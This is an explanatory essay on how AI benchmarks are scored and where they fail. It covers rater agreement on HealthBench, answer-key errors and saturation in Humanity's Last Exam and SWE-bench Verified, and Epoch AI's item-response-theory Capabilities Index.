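At HealthBench's launch, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60, xAI's Grok 3 0.54, Google's Gemini 2.5 0.52 and the older GPT-4o 0.32, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers, alone or by editing a model's answer. Physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024, and the answers they wrote alone scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat replies to medical questions. A doctor might lose points for leaving out advice that seemed too obvious to type, so the result is weak evidence about who would treat a patient better.

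In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' own chats. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians scored 43.7 out of 100 with unlimited time and internet access, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 64.7 for that model on the same test.

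Scores on the original HealthBench have changed much less. A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers:

| Model | Score before adjustment | Average length in characters | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
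| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first before the adjustment and last after it. Before the adjustment, none of the three models beats o3's launch score of 60, though OpenAI may not have run the tests in exactly the same way. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for leading models. Above such a ceiling, changes in score mostly reflect inconsistent marking and flawed criteria, so better answers no longer raise the score much. The height of the ceiling depends partly on how often physicians disagree.

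### How often physicians agree

OpenAI studied agreement among physicians using 34 criteria for important behaviour, such as referring emergencies to a hospital. It applied a criterion to a conversation only if most of the physicians it asked agreed that the criterion fitted, according to AINews' *OpenAI Launches HealthBench to Evaluate AI in Healthcare*. The 3,671 conversations with at least one such criterion form HealthBench Consensus. This subset no longer separates the leading models, as the five that OpenAI lists in the GPT-6 Astra system card all scored between 95.1 and 95.6.

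Physicians can agree that a criterion matters and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether answers met HealthBench criteria. Usually two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

As with the Remote Labor Index, some of the remaining 77.5 percent is agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

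κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 70 percent of items and each passes 60 percent of them. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 36 percent of items (0.6 × 0.6) and both fail 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52 percent by chance. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38, which means the raters are a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

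The table compares this example with a rough calculation for HealthBench, where physicians passed 77 percent of answers, and with two results from Hisada and colleagues, who adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan:

| Judgement | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 52% | 0.38 |
| HealthBench, whether an answer meets a criterion | 77.5% | 65% | 0.36 |
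| Japanese version, whether an answer meets a criterion | 75.6% | about 50% | 0.51 |
| Japanese version, whether a criterion needs changing | 93.7% | about 94% | about 0 |

The Japanese physicians agreed slightly less often than HealthBench's physicians when they marked answers, but their kappa was higher because they passed and failed answers in more equal numbers. When two reviewers checked the criteria, both approved 955 out of 1,020. At least one of them flagged each of the other 65, but they almost never flagged the same ones. Careful reviewers could still get a low kappa if nearly all the criteria are sound, because kappa then depends on a handful of doubtful cases.

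OpenAI compared its model judge with physicians using another statistic, macro F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is the harmonic mean of the proportion of the judge's "met" verdicts that physicians agreed with and the proportion of physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge agreed with. Macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met". A judge that always answered "met" would agree with 77 percent of the physicians' verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44, because its F1 for "not met" would be zero. GPT-4.1, as the judge, scored 0.709. Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the type of conversation, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

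In the Japanese study, all nine model judges agreed more closely with the final verdicts than physicians agreed with each other. These two levels of agreement aren't directly comparable, because the final verdicts came from a review that had settled the physicians' differences. A single physician might also agree more with those verdicts than with one colleague.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4 percent of the variation in HealthBench verdicts to some physicians being harsher or more lenient than others. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but on only 13.4 percent when the medical evidence itself was uncertain, about the same as when nothing was uncertain. More complete conversations would therefore help reduce disagreement, although these kinds of uncertainty explain only about 3 percent of the variation in it.

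Vague criteria may also contribute. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "appropriately recommends urgent care" as an example of wording that leaves the decision to the grader.

### Settling on one verdict

A panel that disagrees can take a majority vote. This is quick, but it gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. It also can't settle a split between two people, and HealthBench had exactly two physicians for 94 percent of cases. The panel can instead discuss the case, which lets someone who noticed an important detail point it out. But discussion also lets a senior or confident member win over colleagues who were right.

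The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a third method in 1979, which estimates each rater's error rates without known answers. It starts with a provisional verdict for each item, such as the majority's. It then estimates how often each rater passes items with a provisional pass and how often the rater passes items with a provisional fail. It uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each item deserves to pass, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

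Suppose the method finds that Dr A is right 90 percent of the time and Drs B and C 60 percent each, and that half of all answers meet the criterion. A passes an answer and the other two fail it. The odds that it really meets the criterion are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1

so the method gives an 80 percent chance that A is right, while a majority vote would fail the answer.

Medical researchers face the same choice when they study a diagnostic test and have no definitive test to compare it with. They often use a panel's diagnosis as the reference standard, and that standard depends on how the panel reaches it. In a 2015 breast biopsy study by Joann Elmore and colleagues, three expert pathologists first diagnosed each biopsy alone and then agreed on a reference diagnosis. Their separate diagnoses were unanimous for 75 percent of the biopsies and matched the reference 90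 percent of the time, so using one expert's first opinion as the standard would have changed about one diagnosis in ten. Other pathologists matched the reference 75.3 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. Some of the diagnoses counted as errors might have been counted as correct if the panel had used a different procedure to set the reference.

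Pathologists also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same atypia biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. They also cite a 2021 analysis by Chen, Mermel and Liu, which found that if repeating the process that produced the reference gives the same label 70 percent of the time, an AI system's agreement with that reference could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent.

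None of these methods can detect an error that all the raters make. The Dawid-Skene method can give wrong results even when only some raters make the same error, because it assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. If Drs B and C share a mistaken belief, the method can overestimate their accuracy because they agree, and count Dr A's correct verdicts as errors.

Raters can also agree perfectly while applying a bad criterion. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One rubric deducted 8 points for correct first-aid advice, and another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medicine.

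Other criteria were correct only in some countries. In a case about chest pain, a translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers written for Japanese users met that criterion. After physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 met it. Adapting the whole rubric raised the score of one Claude Opus 5.5 answer from 0.51 to 0.84. The ranking of 18 models changed much less (Kendall's tau was 0.82), so the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

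### What is hard to list

A common objection to rubrics is that they reward whatever is easy to list in advance. A physician can write "mentions giving fluids", but can't write a criterion for every wrong dose a model might suggest. The haemophilia answer with the added call for help would still score 0.68 if it also recommended a dangerous drug that the rubric didn't mention.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether HealthBench scores fall when an answer contains an error. A model inserted errors one at a time, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, into o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and left the rest of each answer almost unchanged. Clinical reviewers checked 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80 percent of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The most common result was a tie. With ties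 counted as half a win, the original beat the altered version 59.9 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that the scores carried no information about the error. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven, the figure was close to 50 percent.

Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics missed most often, although the reviewers agreed that these errors mattered. Farrow and colleagues also cite work in which training a model to earn rubric points made its answers more complete but less factual. Developers who use rubrics for training as well as testing could therefore make this weakness worse.

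Defenders of rubrics can reply that an unguided judge does worse. Farrow and colleagues tested judges on another set of medical questions with known correct and incorrect answers. The judges told the two apart better with specific rubrics than with general ones. Removing the criteria that checked particular facts reduced the correct answer's win rate on the hardest pairs from 79 to 66 percent, again counting ties as half. This suggests that physicians should write more factual criteria, though they would still have to anticipate the errors. When the researchers added a criterion for each kind of planted error, the judge caught 91 percent of the invented evidence but also often flagged real studies as invented.

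Checking each claim with a web search doesn't require anyone to anticipate the error. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs in which both versions had received the same rubric score. The search-based checker caught about 78 percent of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55 percent of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

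Physicians' direct comparisons provide some support for the rubric results. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a panel of physicians that reviewed 3,500 answers for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The models' lead over physicians therefore probably doesn't come only from turning medical advice into a checklist. But the panel also rated completeness, and a reader impressed by a thorough answer can overlook a wrong dose in it.

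## Humanity's Last Exam, flawed answer keys and saturation

In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Each question has one short reference answer, and a small model, o3-mini, only has to decide whether a response matches it. This takes much less judgement than marking with HealthBench's rubrics. But the scores depend on the answer key being right, and few people are qualified to check answers to questions this specialised.

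### Building an exam that models fail

Leading models were scoring above 90 percent on MMLU, and the organisers wanted something harder. Their preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), said they had designed the exam to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", where closed-ended means that every question has a fixed answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in Nature, no longer describes the exam as final.

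Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Forty-one percent of the questions are about mathematics, and about a quarter are multiple-choice. One question outside mathematics asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone who contributed an accepted question.

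Contributors first had to try their questions on the leading models of the day, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Of more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, and the organisers and reviewers chose the final set. They also kept some questions private, to detect models that do well only on the public ones.

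The reviewers checked whether each question followed the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

### Why the filter collects wrong answers

Every model can fail a question because the question is hard or because its stored answer is wrong. In the second case, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong stored answers, and the models can answer 80 percent of the other 970. The filter removes 776 of the sound questions and leaves 194. It removes hardly any of the 30 flawed ones, because a model would have to make the same mistake as the contributor to match the stored answer. The filter alone therefore raises the share of wrong answers from 3 percent to about 13 percent. HLE's filter was about this strict. It rejected about 81 percent of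 attempts, though some of these may have been repeated tries at the same question.

The filter also lowered the first scores. At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6 and o1 8.0. The organisers had used these four models to reject questions, so their scores were bound to be low. They weren't zero, partly because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. The filter doesn't fully explain the low scores, because DeepSeek R1, which wasn't used in it, scored only 8.5 percent on the questions without images.

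Newer models soon did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6 percent and GPT-5 scored 25.3 percent, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* later reported 48.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3. Part of the initial rise may have occurred because nobody had selected the questions to defeat the newer models.

### The audits and the organisers' reply

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check HLE's chemistry and biology questions. It judged about 29 percent of the answers to be incorrect or misleading based on published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

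The organisers had already been looking for errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Community Feedback Expansion* describes a programme that rewarded people for reporting serious faults and ended on March 21, 2025. The organisers also recruited students from top American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions in full. After the first round, they removed or revised questions with faults like those the students had found. From the second round, they estimated an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4 percent for the public set.

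For biology, chemistry and health, a separate review found about 18 percent disagreement. The organisers note that this would rise to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's figure, if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. They argue that several experts should review each question and that its author should be able to respond, because one reviewer may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed. They also say that some outside reviewers misunderstood multiple-choice questions that ask only for the most plausible option.

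Much of the dispute is therefore about how to settle disagreements, as with the pathologists' panel. Letting authors respond can save a correct answer that depends on obscure knowledge, but authors have an interest in defending their questions. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check against the literature, so the answer key may depend on one person's word.

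A later check of physics questions found a similar rate of errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) selected 99 HLE questions that required several steps of physical reasoning and found that 16 had stored answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

### Correcting the key

The most thorough revision so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times. The team's own experts then made the final decision and approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. For questions they thought repairable, two separate groups of experts proposed corrections, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

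Many of the revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on scores, so these figures don't mean that 1,143 stored answers were wrong. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, the experts found 37 percent of the answers wrong and 60 percent right. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they couldn't decide about most of the answers.

Some corrections are themselves debatable. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. One question was how often the second model should accept a draft when both models are the same. The original answer was less than 100 percent of the time, because graphics chips can produce tiny differences in the calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100 percent, reasoning that the question was about the algorithm, not the hardware. An engineer who had seen such differences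 in practice might have preferred the original answer.

The corrections raised every model's score on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only questions where the team had changed the question itself or the answer:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
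| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The six models rank in the same order before and after the correction, which supports Hardt's view that rankings are more stable than scores. But the gaps between their scores changed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, so the flawed questions had lowered GPT-5.2's score more than Gemini 3 Pro's.

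Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair errors, so their experts may sometimes have accepted a model's plausible mistake. That would make the corrected scores too high. The comparison also included one of Alibaba's own models, Qwen3-Max, but it gained 8.2 points, no more than most of the other models did.

The organisers had also asked models to state their confidence in each answer, and found that the models were often very confident when wrong. On the changed questions, the corrections reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, from 63 to 28. Some of its apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the key.

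### The ceiling

If 10 percent of the stored answers are wrong, a model that gets everything right scores about 90 percent. A model that truly answers a share *a* of questions correctly, on a test where a share *e* of the keys is wrong, scores about

score = a × (1 − e)

This assumes that the model is as accurate on questions with wrong keys as on the others, and that it never matches a wrong key. If all of the organisers' 15.4 percent disagreement came from wrong keys, HLE's ceiling would be about 85 percent. A model could score well above that only by reproducing the key's wrong answers, most likely because it had seen the key in training.

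Wrong keys matter more as models improve. This table shows a test of 100 questions, 10 of which have wrong keys:

| Sound questions answered correctly | Score | Apparent failures | Failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 90 | 45% | 55 | 18% |
| 72 of 90 | 72% | 28 | 36% |
| 81 of 90 | 81% | 19 | 53% |
| 88 of 90 | 88% | 12 | 83% |

When the weakest model's answer is marked wrong, it nearly always is wrong, but five in six of the strongest model's failures come from errors in the answer key. A researcher who studied the strongest model's failures to find out what AI still can't do would mostly be studying the test writers' mistakes.

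### Checking answers in theoretical physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics, asking for answers that are easy to verify but hard to guess. In one problem, the solver has to find a paper about a black hole model in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and solve them numerically. This took an author of the original paper about a day.

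The team avoided two of HLE's difficulties. It kept problems that models could solve, so filtering didn't raise the proportion of wrong answer keys. It also specified values for the quantities in each problem, which made every answer numerical and meant that marking didn't depend on a model judge.

With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Without it, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 46. Chandra and colleagues take the small effect of web access as a sign that leading models have memorised much of the literature. They can't rule out that some solutions leaked, because some of the experts used AI tools to work them out.

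After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two problems had left a convention unspecified. The answer key accepts every convention the models used. Otherwise, each of these problems could have lowered a model's score by two percentage points, since the test has only 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues warn that other ambiguities may remain undetected.

Physicists who doubt an answer can repeat the calculation, which they can't do for an HLE answer that depends on an unpublished experiment. But accepting more answers as correct can only raise a model's score, and it doesn't reveal problems on which the model and the expert made the same mistake. To find those errors, someone would have to solve the problems again independently, which could take an expert up to about a day per problem.

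Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach a well-defined calculation only late in their work, after they have built a theory and chosen a question to answer with it. The models' results show great skill at such calculations, but are much weaker evidence of skill at the earlier steps.

A score of 98 percent also leaves almost no room to measure better models. The benchmark can still compare weaker ones, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 54 percent with web access.

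### How common saturation is

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close together near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models are also tied but may be far below the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model breaks the tie. Saturation can be good news, since it may mean models have mastered the task.

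Akhtar and colleagues compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on each of 60 text benchmarks. They first estimated how large a difference could arise by chance on a test with n questions:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

The saturation index is then

S = e^(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. If the best and fifth-best models score 95 and 92 percent on a 400-question test, SE is 0.078 and the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation.

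The usual formula for sampling error uses n, but Akhtar and colleagues used √n so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. With n, the index in the example falls from 0.86 to 0.05. When they tried n on their own data, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

By their preferred measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends on a debatable choice, but comparisons between benchmarks are more robust. The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the ceiling, so some of the 29 may only have stagnated below it.

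Older benchmarks were saturated more often, with the share rising from 42.9 percent of those less than two years old to 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the team considered all the factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives the same gap more weight when a test has more questions.

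Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Neither keeping the test data private nor asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made a clear difference. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit from privacy. Keeping questions private can prevent a model from memorising the answers, though models may still become good enough to answer nearly all of them.

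### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the fix, and writes a repair. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier version, and three experts reviewed each candidate problem.

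By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them.

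Some tests were too narrow. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the problem description, so correct repairs that used any other name failed. Other tests were too broad. One problem description covered a single fault in a mathematics program, but the tests also checked repairs to two other faults.

The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that o3 had struggled with, which are the most likely to have faults. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If none of these were solvable from the description, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, only three points above the best score at the time.

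Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the project's release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain, though OpenAI didn't say when its models began solving them.

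To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

Some tests rejected correct work and others passed models that remembered the answer, so a change of a few points had no clear meaning. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

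### Harder tests and fresh questions

The most common response to saturation is a harder test, such as HLE after MMLU. The harder test may also saturate quickly. In about a year, the best score on HLE rose from about 8 percent to more than 40 percent, roughly half of the 85 percent that its answer key may allow.

Harder questions need people with more expertise to write and check them, so errors in the answer key become harder to find just as they start to matter more.

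Another response is to keep adding questions. HLE's organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly corrected and expanded version for researchers to move to once models approach the original's ceiling. *PHYRD* (2026) applies the idea to theoretical physics. In its first 106 problems, models must either derive published results or work out what happens when some of the theory's conditions change. Its developers plan to add dated problems from new research, since a model can't have memorised a solution that appeared after its training ended.

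New questions need the same careful checking as the old ones, and *PHYRD* calls for a review of the premises, derivations and marking criteria with every update. Changing the questions also makes results harder to compare over time, as WMT's organisers found with translation. *PHYRD* keeps records of each version, so readers can at least tell which questions a score refers to.

### Easy questions, answered every time

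In November 2026, Google launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary questions about text and images. In one example from Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The benchmark measures whether a model gets such questions right every time, even when the wording or details change slightly.

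Requiring consistency spreads out scores that would otherwise bunch together. Suppose one model answers each version of a question correctly 99 percent of the time and another 97 percent, and their errors are independent. If each must answer ten versions correctly to get credit, the first succeeds 90 percent of the time and the second 74 percent, so the gap between them grows from 2 points to more than 16. That difference matters, for example, to a business that asks a model the same simple question thousands of times a day.

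To keep the benchmark up to date, Google is holding a public competition for everyday questions that today's models still get wrong. HLE used the same kind of filter and collected questions with wrong answer keys, but almost anyone can check an answer like the colour of a letter. The test can still saturate, and Google says leading models have made significant progress on it in the past six months.

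### Reading how models solved the questions

Two students can both get full marks even if one goes straight to the solution and the other tries several wrong methods first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and other institutions, tests whether similar differences between models could help to estimate their abilities after their scores have converged. It uses transcripts, which are full records of a model's reasoning, messages and use of tools.

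The researchers simulated saturation using older models and existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they took seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. A question counted as saturated if the three best references had all answered it correctly. The researchers then gave the method under test only the new models' correct solutions to the saturated questions and used it to predict how well the same models would do on the harder ones. They measured ability on the harder questions with item response theory, which estimates the models' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

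The best method had a model judge compare pairs of solutions to the same question. The researchers used the reference models, whose abilities they knew, to convert the judge's preferences into predictions. Across 16 new models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used no transcripts. In unsquared terms, the typical error fell by a factor of about 2.3. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the solutions or having a judge score them one at a time, were not significantly better than the baseline.

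The baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of models from the previous six months, and new models are usually better. A forecast that assumed the usual rate of improvement would have been harder to beat. Still, the judge must have picked up real information from the solutions, since all of them were correct.

The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Much of the information was in the models' reasoning. Removing the reasoning made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. This could be a problem for commercial models, because companies often hide the reasoning. However, in a coding test with the reasoning removed, the method still beat the baseline for all six commercial models tested.

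The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. With models from late 2024 as references, the judge greatly underestimated the reasoning models' ability in mathematics. The average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the longer solutions don't fully explain the judge's mistakes.

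The size of the jump in ability may not be the explanation either, because in the main tests predictions were no less accurate for models far better than the references. The researchers think reasoning models changed the relationship between how a solution looks and the ability of the model that wrote it. A company that relied on this method in early 2025 would have missed one of the largest recent advances in mathematical ability.

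## Combining benchmarks into one scale in the Epoch Capabilities Index

When researchers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, new models become more difficult to compare with old ones, because few models have taken both tests. Running old models on the new test, or new models on the old one, often doesn't help. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first GPT and the more capable GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath's hard mathematics problems. Much later models, such as o1 and o3, would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

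The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to put all these models on one scale. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, described the method in a paper that Google DeepMind funded. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks.

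In ordinary item response theory, each item is a single question. Epoch AI often has only a model's overall score on a benchmark, so it treats the whole benchmark as one item. This lets it use many more results, but how much a set of questions counts then depends on how they are grouped into benchmarks. For example, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count twice as much.

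### Capability, difficulty and slope

The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. In WeirdML, models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks, and in ARC-AGI they solve visual puzzles:

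| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more points on the index to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is near its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of abilities.

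To get from a score to a capability, one runs the formula backwards. With a slope of 1, it becomes

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

If one model scores 88 percent on a benchmark and another scores 27 percent, the first model's capability is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2 units, above the benchmark's difficulty, and the second's is about 1 unit below it. The two models are therefore about 3 units apart, however difficult the benchmark is.

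### Linking tests through shared models

Suppose an old model A has taken only an easy test, a new model C has taken only a hard one, and model B has taken both. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test's difficulty is set to 0:

| Model | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 3) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 4 |

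B's score on the easy test puts it 2 units above A. B is 1 unit below the hard test's difficulty, so that difficulty must be 3. C is 1 unit above that, at 4. A and C have no test in common, but the formula puts them 4 units apart. It also predicts that A would get about 5 percent on the hard test and C about 98 percent on the easy one.

Estimating the slopes takes more models. If the gaps between several models, calculated with the backwards formula, are always twice as large on the hard test as on the other, then the hard test has twice the slope. Ho and colleagues had to find 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. No set of 255 values could reproduce all 1,324 scores exactly, so a program searched for the set that came closest. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explained an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores.

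The published index now uses a Bayesian version of this method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to be included. Scores near 0 or 100 percent provide little information about capability, because the curve is almost flat there. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which hardly any model had yet done well.

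The benchmark scores don't determine where the scale's zero is or how large its units are. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

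These two models have no uncertainty on the published scale, and every other model's interval shows its position relative to them. An Epoch AI table gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 134.3 points, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7, so the results don't firmly establish that it was better than the June version.

### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. In the analysis by Ho and colleagues, growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on the same scale is 0.56 units, so the leading models' yearly gain rose from less than two-thirds of that difference to more than all of it.

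Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting accelerations on simulated data. When the speed of progress suddenly doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months if the data were moderately noisy. But it also detected an acceleration in an average of 38 percent of simulations that contained none. The increase in the real data, 1.95 times, was just below the doubling they used as their threshold.

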